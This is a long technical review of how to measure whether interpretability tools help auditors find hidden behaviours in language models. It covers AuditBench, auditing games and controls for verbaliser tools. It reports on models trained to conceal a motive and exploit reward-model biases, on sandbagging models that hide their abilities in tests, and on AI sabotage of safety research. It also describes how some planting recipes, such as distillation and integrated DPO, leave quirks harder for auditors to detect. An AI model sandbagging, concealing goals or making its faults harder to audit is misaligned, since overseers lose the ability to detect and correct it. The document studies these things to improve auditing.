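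The investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the root cause of the target's odd habits, not just list them. The root cause is that the target knows about these biases and exploits them. Sonnet 4.6 was chosen because it did not know the published paper about this target, and an investigator that had read the paper could have named the answer without any tools. The researchers varied whether the investigator had an NLA, an SAE and the ability to search the target's training data.

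*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that agents without access to the training data found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs when they had an NLA, and in less than 3% when they did not, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, then read NLA descriptions that identified the habit as a known reward-model bias. The SAE did not reliably help in any condition. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

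Access to training data changed the value of the NLA:

- With all of the training data, the NLA still raised the success rate.
- With only the pretraining data, which included the invented study, the NLA added nothing. Agents searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once.

Agents with only the pretraining data did better than agents with all the training data. The agents seemed to expect the cause to be in the later stages of training, and mostly searched that data when they had it. The NLA was therefore most useful when the agent had no easier way to find the answer, and for real faults there may be no training document that reveals the cause.

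The uplift without training data is at least 9 points, but several features of the game favoured the NLA. A report counted as a success only if it established that the target knew of the biases as a documented phenomenon. The researchers reasonably extended an older grading rubric to accept evidence of this from the model's internals. But an agent that can only talk to a model trained to conceal its motive has little chance of getting such evidence, so the baseline was probably close to zero. The researchers also placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work on this target had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer described individual biases but not the root cause, and an auditor with an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

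The NLA helped agents connect odd habits they had already noticed, but even with it they missed the connection in at least 85% of runs. It did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and treats the results with caution.

### What ten guesses leave unmeasured

An AuditBench investigation succeeds if any of the agent's ten candidates is right. A report with one correct candidate and nine false ones gets the same score as a report with only the correct one. The instructions call for close to ten candidates and for the agent to keep searching even after it is certain.

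This makes a success rate look more impressive than the individual guesses. If the ten guesses were independent and each had probability $p$ of being right, the success rate would be

$$1 - (1-p)^{10}.$$

A rate of 58% would then need a $p$ of only about 8%. Real guesses are neither independent nor equally good, but the calculation shows that a list can score well even when each guess is rarely right. A tool could raise the score just by making the guesses more varied.

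Allowing ten guesses is reasonable if the tool is meant to suggest hypotheses that someone will check afterwards with little effort. It is less suitable if a company will use the report to decide whether to release a model. Researchers could get a stricter measure from the same investigations by also scoring the agent's top guess alone and counting the wrong guesses in each report.

Counting wrong candidates is hard because a model can have real faults that nobody planted. When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned their agents' transcripts for such faults, they found that many KTO-trained models sometimes continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message. A bug in the training data caused this, so the researchers fixed it, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An agent that had reported the fault would have been right about the model but earned no credit. To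 count false claims fairly, someone therefore has to test each claim on the target model instead of only comparing it with the planted answer.

### False accusations and innocent models

AuditBench also uses only target models with planted behaviours. The agent knows this, so it never has to decide whether anything is wrong. The benchmark therefore cannot show how often an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, or whether a tool makes such false reports more common.

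The omission matters because serious hidden faults may be rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of models with a fault, $s$ the share of those that the auditor flags, and $f$ the share of innocent models that the auditor flags. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) provides real figures for a related task, in which people read records of AI research and judged whether an AI had sabotaged it. They flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases ($s$ = 55%) and 17 of 49 cases without sabotage ($f$ = 35%), so 64% of their flags were correct. If only 1% of cases involved sabotage and auditors flagged at the same rates, only 1.6% of flags would be correct. Auditors who knew sabotage was rare might flag fewer cases, but they would then also catch less sabotage.

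A tool can raise $s$ and still make an auditor less reliable. Suppose it increases the share of faulty models that the auditor flags from 40% to 50%, and the share of fault-free models flagged from 10% to 30%. AuditBench would record an uplift of 10 points, but if 5% of models are faulty, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 17% to 8%. The original honesty-steering tool seems likely to have this problem, since the steered models output confessions to faults they did not have.

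*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute that included innocent models. One team trained five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning they concealed their abilities during tests. The other three performed normally but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. To win, the investigating team had to assign each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each innocent one no more than 50%.

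The investigators lost the game. In the first phase they classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and flagging all three innocent ones. In the second phase they could also train the models, and they classified two correctly. Without the innocent models, the first phase would have shown a 50% success rate. Because the investigators flagged every innocent model too, a flag from them was weak evidence of sandbagging. With five models and one team, the game cannot provide a reliable error rate, and it had no separate no-tool arm from which to estimate uplift.

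Shenoy and colleagues later attached a version of their introspection adapter to the two sandbagging models. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of responses included a claim of some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that do not sandbag. The adapter's output carries some information about sandbagging, but a single claim is weak evidence.

An uplift experiment could measure false accusations by adding innocent models to both arms and not telling investigators how many there are. The innocent models should go through the same kind of training as the others, with harmless material in place of the planted behaviour. Otherwise, a tool could tell them apart from the others just by detecting fine-tuning. Some should also have harmless peculiarities, as in the sandbagging game, because a real auditor has to distinguish an odd habit from a dangerous one.

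## How the planting method changes the measured benefit

Even an auditing game that includes models with no planted behaviour doesn't show whether a tool would work on a behaviour that nobody planted. Narrow fine-tuning, the usual way to plant a behaviour, may leave a mark in the activations that a naturally acquired behaviour would not. A tool can then succeed by detecting that mark, in which case the measured uplift will disappear in a real audit.

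*Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) explains why such a mark is likely. A model finetuned only on data about one subject can over-represent that subject everywhere, because the training never tests how it behaves on anything else. Slocum had planted false facts in models to build a test for auditors, and found that the models brought up the facts in conversations only loosely related to them. A logit-lens analysis also showed the facts in the activations before anyone had asked a relevant question, so the test was too easy.

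They also give reasons not to dismiss narrow fine-tuning. Some companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data, so auditors may encounter real models trained this way. A future model's tendency to scheme might also be easy to see in its activations even when it has no occasion to scheme.

### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured the problem in 33 planted-behaviour models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the models had learned false facts. Others gave harmful advice or guarded a secret word, and one loved cats. The method needs the original model as well as the fine-tuned one:

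1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of web text that have nothing to do with the planted behaviour.
2. At each of the first five token positions $j$, subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and average over the $N$ passages:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right).$$

3. Turn $\bar\delta_j$ into tokens with the logit lens or with Patchscope, which inserts the difference into a short prompt and reads off the model's next token.
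4. Steer the fine-tuned model by adding $\bar\delta_j$ to its activations while it answers unrelated prompts.

In averages by type of behaviour and base model, 20% to 80% of the top Patchscope tokens at the most revealing position concerned the planted subject. Steering revealed the subject just as clearly. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model gave a steered reply that included a "cozy cat coffee".

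An investigator agent with these outputs and five questions identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without them identified it for 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions. Both agents could also question the original model, so the 52-point uplift came from the activation differences, not from access to a second model.

Much of that uplift may come from the training method. Training on a moderately narrow field left a weaker trace, and ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the trace. When every training example shares a subject, a model can predict the examples better by keeping that subject active all the time. When they replaced the part of each activation that lay along the trace with the original model's value, all three models they tested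 predicted their training data less well, and two predicted unrelated text better.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding one unrelated passage for every ten planted documents weakened them substantially, and with equal amounts the agents' average grade never rose above 2 out of 5. But one of the three models, a small Llama, also learned the false facts less firmly. A trace may therefore be weak just because the behaviour is weak, so a fair comparison of planting methods has to hold the strength of the behaviour constant.

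### One quirk, seven recipes

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues ran that comparison in July 2026, in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks: belief in false facts about baking cakes (bake at 450°F, add a quarter cup of vanilla), a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. The target models were versions of OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, two open-weight models with about a billion parameters each.

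Two of the planting methods, training on transcripts and training on synthetic documents, also appear in AuditBench. Two others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

| Method | What the model learns from | When |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | Pairs whose preferred reply shows the quirk, making up less than 2.5% of a normal set of preference data | During a normal stage of post-training |
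| Post-hoc DPO | Pairs whose preferred reply shows the quirk | Afterwards |
| Transcripts | Conversations that show the quirk | Afterwards |
| Synthetic documents | Documents that express the quirk indirectly | Afterwards |

Each of the three later methods came in two versions, one with only quirk data and one with an equal amount of unrelated data added. With the first method, that makes seven recipes. Three quirks, seven recipes and two base models give 42 models. Another 19 models repeat some of the training with reordered or regenerated data, for a total of 61.

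To keep the strength of the quirk constant, the researchers measured its expression rate:

$$\text{QER} = \frac{\text{replies that show the quirk}}{\text{replies to prompts that should trigger it}}.$$

Szablewski and colleagues used 435 trigger prompts per quirk and adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the recipes for each quirk had similar expression rates. In the main comparison, the rates were 23% to 32% for cake baking, 9% to 15% for Italian food and 72% to 81% for submarines. Without this step, a tool might seem to work better on one recipe only because that recipe had produced a stronger quirk. They point out that existing benchmarks rarely match expression rates, even those that vary the training method, such as AuditBench.

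The researchers also checked whether the quirk was visible without any tool. An AI investigator that did not know the quirk read each model's ordinary replies to 20 unrelated prompts and guessed what was odd about the model. The guesses were nearly worthless for most models, but the replies revealed the quirk in the submarine models trained on synthetic documents. The researchers left those models out of the main analysis because a correct guess by an investigator with both replies and tool output would have been weak evidence that the tool helped.

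### How much the recipe matters

The researchers tested activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens is a variant of the logit lens that estimates how later layers would transform an activation. By default, all four tools used the difference between the model with the planted quirk and a reference model without it.

Among OLMo's submarine models, equally quirky models can have very different logit-lens results. The last column gives the average probability that the lens assigned to quirk-related tokens at the model's final layer.

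| Recipe | Expression rate | Probability on quirk-related tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts only | 75% | 68.7% |
| Post-hoc DPO only | 75% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts with unrelated data | 77% | 16.2% |
| Post-hoc DPO with unrelated data | 78% | 9.5% |
| Integrated DPO | 81% | 3.4% |

The model that brought up submarines most often was the hardest to read, 20 times harder than the easiest. The order was different for Italian food, where the transcript-trained models scored about 0.1% at most and the integrated model reached 2.4% at its best layer, though scores this low may be noise.

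Rankings also shifted with the tool and the base model. Switching from OLMo to Gemma mostly preserved the order of the training recipes for Italian food but changed it substantially for cake baking. When the researchers regenerated the submarine data with a language model, the new models were generally harder to read at a similar expression rate, and the recipes again ranked differently. Reordering the training data made little difference, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain the gaps. However, the researchers only had the resources to run this test for cake baking, which the tools read poorly.

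Integrated DPO had the lowest or second-lowest score with activation oracles and steering for nearly every quirk on both base models. It is also the recipe closest to how a developer might create a quirk by accident, since the quirk examples are a small part of a large and varied training set.

### Distilled models

Distillation produced even harder targets. A planted model, the teacher, answered prompts in the area of its quirk. A clean student built on the other base model then trained on those answers until it expressed the quirk about as often as the teacher did. The researchers made 96 students this way.

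An investigator using activation oracles guessed correctly 41.1% of the time on the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time on their students. Among the students, accuracy was 28.9% when the teacher was trained on transcripts, 21.7% when it was trained on documents and 5.6% when it was trained with DPO. Noise could account for much of the 5.6%, since the researchers estimated that judges could credit up to 6.4% of guesses about models with a different quirk.

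Students of post-hoc DPO teachers were at least as hard to read as integrated models and took much less compute to train. An integrated run took about four hours on four high-end processors, while post-hoc training took about half an hour on one. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the artificial style of the planted data makes directly trained models easy to read, and that students are harder to read because they learn from the teacher's ordinary answers.

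Twelve of the students complicate this explanation. Their teachers had no training on the quirk and showed it only because of a prompt. These students also learned from ordinary-looking answers, yet the oracle read them unusually well. They are not a clean counterexample, because some of them also showed the quirk in unrelated conversations or in the black-box check. Every student had a different base model from its teacher, so it remains unclear whether distillation within one model family would hide a quirk as well.

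### Why mixing in other data gave no consistent result

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. In eight OLMo comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, mixing clearly lowered the activation oracle's accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two and made almost no difference in the other four.

Matching may explain part of the disagreement. Minder and colleagues kept the amount of planted data fixed and let the strength of the behaviour vary, while Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength roughly fixed, which often required more training. For cake baking on OLMo, the mixed DPO model saw 13,504 examples, half of them about the quirk, while the unmixed model saw 2,688. The mixed model therefore saw about two and a half times as much quirk data, which could restore some of the trace that dilution removed. The two teams also used different kinds of training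 data, so matching probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason for it. In every comparison they ran, it made the model's written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's, because the model picked up habits such as bullet lists from the added conversations. Their preferred remedy is to move the fine-tuned weights part of the way back towards the original ones:

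$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

In one model with a planted age bias, setting $q$ to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before, while moving towards the original weights restored medical accuracy and natural reasoning.

### The reference model

An auditor may have no clean version of the model to subtract, because many deployed models have no obvious clean counterpart and an earlier checkpoint does not help if it already has the fault. This is a serious limitation. Without the reference, none of the five submarine models in the table above scored more than 0.002% at that layer, including the one that had scored 68.7% with it. Activation oracles also did better with a reference wherever the results were above noise.

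The reference model need not be the planted model's exact predecessor. Minder and colleagues got similar grades when they compared a planted chat model with the base model from before any chat training. Szablewski and colleagues tried a reference model that had gone through similar training without the quirk. Activation oracles and steering often gave roughly similar results with this reference, but the logit lens often did not.

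An uplift experiment should treat the reference model as a separate resource from the tool. If only the tool arm has the reference model, part of the gain may come from comparing the two models, which evaluators could do without the tool by sending both the same prompt. Minder and colleagues handled this well by letting agents in both arms question both models.

### What matching leaves uncontrolled

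Two models can have the same expression rate and still differ in other ways. In a forum summary of *The Model Organism Lottery*, the researchers say they suspect this is true of their own models. Wang and colleagues confirmed it when they retested 19 of the OLMo models. Two models with the cake-baking quirk showed it equally often, but one of them repeated itself uselessly in ordinary chat.

Such damage can make a tool look worse than it is. Across the 19 models, the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Narrow fine-tuning can therefore bias an experiment in either direction, by leaving a trace that helps the tool or by degrading the model until the tool fails. The evidence is only correlational, and the relationship doesn't always hold. Among Wang and colleagues' own medical models, those with a planted gender bias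 revealed less of it when they had kept more of their chat ability.

The scores also measure readability, not uplift. The judge for the two lenses already knew the quirk and only had to recognise related tokens. The investigators for steering and activation oracles had to guess the quirk, but they worked from fixed outputs and could not question the target. AuditBench's tool-to-agent gap gives reason to doubt that a more readable model always leads to a better investigation. Results on a billion-parameter model's fondness for submarines may also be a poor guide to results on deception in a frontier model.

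The main objection to single-recipe tests still holds despite these limits, because a tool's score can change twentyfold when only the recipe changes. The limits do mean that nobody knows which recipe best represents a natural fault. The CHIVE experiment found no uplift on natural behaviour, which would fit the view that planted behaviours are too easy, but the question in that experiment was also different.

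### Designing around the recipe

In an uplift experiment, researchers should plant each behaviour in several ways, including at least one integrated or distilled version, and match expression rates before anyone uses a tool. They should also compare each target's general ability and ordinary chat with the original model's to spot damaged targets.

Each recipe then needs its own no-tool arm as well as its own tool arm, because the recipe also affects what evaluators can learn from ordinary replies, as happened with the document-trained submarine models.

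Reporting only the average uplift across recipes would hide how much the uplift depends on the recipe. Suppose a tool adds 40 points on transcript-trained models and 5 on distilled ones. A benchmark in which three-quarters of the models are transcript-trained would show an average uplift of about 31 points, and one with the opposite mix would show about 14 for the same tool. A developer whose model resembles the distilled ones should expect about 5.

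## Controls that show the gain comes from internal evidence

An uplift that holds across several planting methods may still not come from the target model's internals. Evaluators with a tool have more text to read and usually spend longer on each case. If the tool contains a language model, they also benefit from that model's knowledge and computation. Even a useless output may prompt them to reconsider a hasty verdict. Evaluators in a no-tool arm have none of these advantages, so outperforming them shows only that the tool and its side effects together helped.

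The remedy is to add arms in which evaluators get everything except the internal evidence.

| Control | What it rules out if the real tool still does better |
|---|---|
| The same describing model, given the target's text instead of its activations | The gain came from a second reading of the text |
| The same tool, given activations from another model or case | The tool gives generic answers, or answers from its own knowledge |
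| Random or shuffled tool output | The gain came from extra reading or a prompt to think |
| The same budget spent on black-box questions | The gain came from extra computation or more attempts |
| A strong model's guesses from a description of the behaviour | Anyone could have thought of the explanation without the tool |

### Privileged information

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) apply the first control most thoroughly. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not through black-box access such as prompting. They tested verbalisers, language models that describe another model's activations in words. Activation oracles and NLAs are both verbalisers.

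Suppose a target model reads a text about paella, and a verbaliser that has only the activations reports that the dish comes from Spain. The target may have represented Spain internally, or the verbaliser may have recovered the word "paella" from the activations and supplied the country from its own knowledge. To test this, Li and colleagues gave the verbaliser's underlying language model the text and the question, with no activations. If it answers as well as the verbaliser, the task does not require privileged information.

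The experiments tested two methods on six sets of questions from earlier work on verbalisers, such as which currency a country uses or which company makes a product. LIT trains the verbaliser and gives it the activations at every token, while Patchscopes needs no training and inserts a single activation into a prompt. In each case, the verbaliser and the target were versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model.

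| Method | Average accuracy, Llama | Average accuracy, Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only, no activations | 64% | 68% |

On average, the activations added nothing, but results varied by task. LIT on Llama did significantly better than text alone at naming an athlete's sport (84% against 76%) and significantly worse at naming a dish's country (45% against 58%).

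Li and colleagues then showed how a verbaliser could succeed without privileged information. They trained another model to reconstruct the target's input from its activations. Given the activations at every token, this model recovered the text almost word for word. An ordinary Llama model that answered from these reconstructions also averaged about 64%. The benchmarks therefore measure whether the activations still contain the input, and an evaluator with the transcript already has that input.

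### Facts that only the target knows

A tool can also beat the text-only control for the wrong reason, as Li and colleagues found. They trained target models on biographies of 72 invented people, then had verbalisers read the activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. At first, each person's facts were plausible for their name. Mohammad Aziz, for example, came from Pakistan and liked cricket. LIT named the right country for 72% of people on Llama, compared with 36% for the text-only control. On Ministral, the figures were 100% and 3%.

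This result is weaker evidence of privileged information than it looks, because the text-only models often refused to answer or ran past the 20 tokens that counted for scoring. Li and colleagues therefore trained new targets on the same names with shuffled facts, so that Mohammad Aziz now came from France. LIT's accuracy on Llama fell to 3%, but it was 94% when the researchers scored the same kind of activations against the original, stereotypical countries. LIT had evidently inferred the name from the activations and predicted the country from the name, regardless of what the target had learned.

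In a third version, the names, countries and foods were all made up. Both verbalisers scored zero on Llama, although the target could recall between 50% and 92% of the facts, depending on the type of fact.

These experiments used small models and fairly early methods. *Activation Oracles* reports that oracles trained on more varied data recovered biographical facts that the target model had learned in fine-tuning and that were not in its input. Some verbalisers may therefore pass the control, so the failures are best read as a reason to run it on each new tool.

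### How much text the control should get

An activation can reflect everything the target model has processed so far, so a fair text-only control needs all of that text. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked an oracle why a reasoning model was about to change course. A language model given only the few tokens from which the activations came answered none of 181 cases correctly. When also given the user's prompt, it answered 51 correctly.

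The oracle gave correct and specific answers for roughly 230 of about 2,300 such changes of course. About 100 remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. In a multiple-choice version with only 15 questions, the oracle scored 66% and a language model 47%, a difference of three answers. The language model was also given little more than the word "Wait".

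A fair comparison also has to give the oracle enough activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* found that on a similar task, an oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the final activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score was better than that of a language model with the full text. Testing only the final activation would have made the oracle look useless.

The strictest version of this control is a text-only twin, a model trained on the same questions as the oracle but given the text instead of activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that a twin tried early in the project performed about as well as the oracle, but it doesn't treat this as strong evidence because of doubts about the run.

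### Activations from the wrong place

A tool's answers should change when the activations it is given change. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checks this across models with planted behaviours, where each model is associated with a different word. For one base model, the word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models that had nothing to do with books, so a high hit rate for the book model would mean little. Szablewski and colleagues similarly estimated their noise level from guesses about models with a different quirk.

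Researchers can build the correction into the score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* rescales how closely a reconstructed activation $\hat h$ matches the real one $h$, using the average match with unrelated activations as the floor:

$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

If the raw match is 0.8 and unrelated activations already give 0.6, the corrected score is only 0.5.

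Swapping in another model's activations also tests whether a verbaliser's answers come from the target model or from the verbaliser's own training. Li and colleagues trained a verbaliser on the invented people, then gave it activations from a target that had not been trained on them. With LIT, the verbaliser still answered 12% to 45% of questions correctly. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, since each type of fact had at most ten possible answers.

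Li and colleagues also had a model from one family read the activations of a model from another. When Ministral read Llama's activations, LIT's accuracy on the six original question sets was 0% to 20%, compared with 41% to 84% when Llama read its own. Patchscopes, restricted to one layer, did poorly with either reader, at 4% to 22% for Llama and 0% to 14% for Ministral. A reader from another family would be a useful control if it worked, because it would share less of the target's knowledge. But these failures are weak evidence about whether Llama's activations held privileged information, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate.

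The cleanest swap keeps the words the same and changes only the model's state. Jakkli and colleagues gave a model problems with or without a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool, and inserted identical neutral phrases into its reasoning on both versions. They then gave an oracle the activations on those phrases and asked whether the model lacked information. The oracle classified both versions the same way in 53 of 54 pairs. *Building Better Activation Oracles* includes a similar test in its benchmark and reports that its improved oracles do significantly better.

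Jakkli and colleagues also found a case where nearby text cannot explain the oracle's success. When they steered a model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it became visible in the replies, while a language model that read those replies did not detect it.

### Sham tools

The controls so far test the tool's output. A sham tool, like the one proposed for sandwiching experiments, tests how the output affects the evaluator. The simplest sham is the tool's real output for a different case, in the same format and at the same length. Evaluators are not told whether they have the sham.

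If the sham output comes from an obviously unrelated case, such as one about video streamers when the transcript is about cooking, evaluators will notice and ignore it. If the output is plausible but wrong, it may mislead them and lower their scores below those of evaluators with no tool. The real tool would then look good by comparison, so a study with a sham arm still needs a no-tool arm. Nguyen and colleagues included both arms in their image experiment, with the control heatmap as the sham.

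Another sham control for a verbaliser is to run it without activations. Jakkli and colleagues did this with Chinese models that give false answers on politically sensitive topics. The verbaliser's answers were as good or better without activations than with them. It was a fine-tuned Qwen model that already contained the censored facts, and its fine-tuning seems to have made it more likely to state them. An auditor who had run only the normal version could easily have attributed the answers to the target's activations.

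### Matching the budget

Some tools do a lot of computation before the evaluator sees any output. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues queried the activation oracle five times at every token position in 50 prompts, while the no-tool agent could only chat with the target. A budget-matched arm would use the same amount of money or number of model calls to question the target, much as AuditBench's scaffolded black-box tools did.

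The number of attempts also affects the score. Patchscopes produces one answer for each layer of the verbaliser, 32 in Llama's case, and the standard scoring counts a question as correct if any of them is right. On the people with shuffled facts, Patchscopes got 24% of favourite sports and 27% of favourite board games. Li and colleagues then asked an ordinary Llama model the same questions 32 times each, without activations, and it got 19% of both, so most of the apparent success came from having 32 tries.

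Simple black-box methods can also match tools that only seem to use the target model's internals. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding how one model's behaviour differs from another's. Both start with the two models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts.

- **The language-model method** has a language model list the differences between each pair of replies, then groups similar differences and summarises each group.
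- **The SAE method** feeds the replies to a third model and looks for SAE features that are active more often on one model's replies than on the other's.

The SAE takes the third model's activations as input, so both methods use only the outputs of the models being compared, and the SAE is just another way of describing that text.

Kempf and colleagues scored each proposed difference on 500 new prompts. Accuracy was how often a difference, when it appeared, pointed to the right model. For two fine-tuned models, both methods averaged above 87%. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the SAE method was more accurate (72% against 63%). The SAE method often picked out specific words or symbols, while the language-model method described broader patterns. Only the language-model method detected that a model trained on risky financial advice wrote much shorter replies (68 tokens on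 average, compared with 496).

Neither method discovered that one model had learned to assume its user was female. Kempf and colleagues checked the 57 prompts most likely to reveal the assumption and found it in fewer than 7% of replies, with no significant difference from the original model. They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed it, but they did not test this. The model does show the assumption when someone asks what to wear to a wedding, so the auditor in a black-box arm should also be free to choose prompts.

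Guessing from a description of the behaviour takes even fewer resources, since the guessing model never interacts with the target. Karvonen and colleagues used this control on the published NLA case studies.

### Splitting a 12-point gain

Several controls can separate one uplift into parts with different causes, as this example with invented numbers shows. Evaluators judge whether a model deceived its user, and those with the tool take about 20 minutes per case instead of 10. Each arm produces 400 verdicts.

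| What the evaluator has | Correct | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, 10 minutes | 60% | |
| Transcript, 20 minutes | 63% | 3 points from extra time |
| The same, plus a text-only twin's description of the transcript | 67% | 4 points from extra text |
| The same time, with the tool's description of the activations instead | 72% | 5 points from internals |

In symbols, the uplift is the sum of the three steps:

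$$U = (A_{\text{time}} - A_0) + (A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{time}}) + (A_{\text{tool}} - A_{\text{text}}) = 3 + 4 + 5 = 12.$$

Comparing the tool with the first row alone would have credited it with all 12 points. If a further arm with shuffled descriptions scored 62%, irrelevant text would not have helped, so the 4 points from extra text would have to come from what the twin wrote.

The split depends on the order of the steps, because extra time may help someone more when they have a description to study. It is also harder to measure than the total. If the verdicts are independent, the 12-point gain and the 5-point gain each have a 95% interval of a little over 6 points either way. The interval for the 5-point gain includes zero, so this study would confirm that the package helps but not that the internals contribute anything.

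### Trading access for data and computation

An auditor without access to internals might get the same result by using more data or computation. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied access, data and computation together. Their auditors were small neural networks, trained to do three kinds of audit from the information each condition allowed. Access ranged from outputs alone to every hidden layer, data was the number of queries or transcripts, and computation was the size of the auditing network.

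The first audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The second checked whether a developer had passed off the classifier's response to one input as its response to another. The third detected lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

| Audit and measure | More access | More data | Larger auditing network |
|---|---|---|---|
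| Fairness gap (reduction in error) | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Swapped responses (AUROC) | Decisive: 0.50 with predictions only, about 0.19 higher with full access | Little gain beyond about 100 queries | Little gain beyond the smallest networks |
| Lies (AUROC) | 0.13 from the first hidden layer, at most 0.01 from each one after | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 |

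The pattern makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of the outputs, while a swapped response is chosen to look like a normal output. For detecting lies, more data could partly replace access to hidden layers. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. For one of the four models, Mistral, more data could fully make up for the missing layers.

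The lie-detection result also shows why input controls matter. The models lied because a system prompt told them to, and the auditing networks did not receive that prompt. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the networks may partly have detected the instruction itself. If so, an auditor who could read the system prompt would gain much less from the activations. Even with full access and the most data, AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that the networks had not trained on. For one of these kinds, more access made detection worse.

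These results come from trained classifiers, which cannot choose their own questions or misread an explanation. They indicate what information each level of access provides, but a person or AI agent might use that information better or worse than the classifiers did.

### When the source of the gain matters

An auditor deciding now whether to use an available tool can reasonably ignore how much of the gain comes from internal evidence. If the tool raises accuracy by 12 points at an acceptable cost, it is worth using even if most of the benefit comes from slowing down and reading a good summary. The auditor should still compare it with cheaper options, since the text-only twin in the example provides 7 of the 12 points without access to weights.

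The source of the gain matters when someone has to justify access to model internals, which companies resist giving to outside auditors, partly to protect trade secrets. In the example, only 5 of the 12 points support the auditor's request. The other 7 could be obtained without internals, using a stopwatch and a language model, so quoting all 12 would overstate the case for access.

The source of a gain also matters when the target may change. A gain that depends on the transcript can disappear if later training makes the target's visible text more misleading, and one that depends on the verbaliser's own knowledge can disappear when the target knows something the verbaliser does not, which is when an auditor most needs the tool. *Building Better Activation Oracles* makes a similar distinction. If a text-only twin matched oracles on every task, oracles would still help researchers learn what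 a particular activation contains, but would be no better than the twin for monitoring.

Finally, showing that a tool improves evaluators' accuracy is not enough to justify citing its output as evidence of what a model believed or intended. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard NLA training makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. Such descriptions could help evaluators overall even if the sentence an auditor quotes is false.

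## Measuring appropriate reliance and deference

A tool can raise an evaluator's score without improving the evaluator's judgement. Suppose evaluators are right on 60% of cases on their own and a tool points to the right answer on 70%. An evaluator who copies the tool's answers without reading the transcripts gains 10 points. That uplift is real, and the information behind it may even come from the target model's internals, but the evaluator no longer checks anything. If the tool starts to give wrong answers on a new model, the evaluator will give the same wrong answers.

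Average accuracy hides this deference because evaluators who copy the tool's answer and evaluators who check it differ mainly on cases where the tool is wrong. A good tool is rarely wrong, so those cases barely change the average. To detect deference, researchers have to look at cases where the evaluator and the tool disagree, so they need to know what the evaluator thought before seeing the tool's output.

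### Judging before and after

The standard procedure comes from research on how people take advice. The evaluator studies a case and answers without the tool, then sees the tool's output and either keeps or changes the answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI advice, 20 of which used this sequence.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two rates from the answers. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that the evaluator corrects when the tool is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that the evaluator keeps when the tool is wrong:

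$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected, tool right}}{\text{all wrong first answers, tool right}}, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept, tool wrong}}{\text{all right first answers, tool wrong}}.$$

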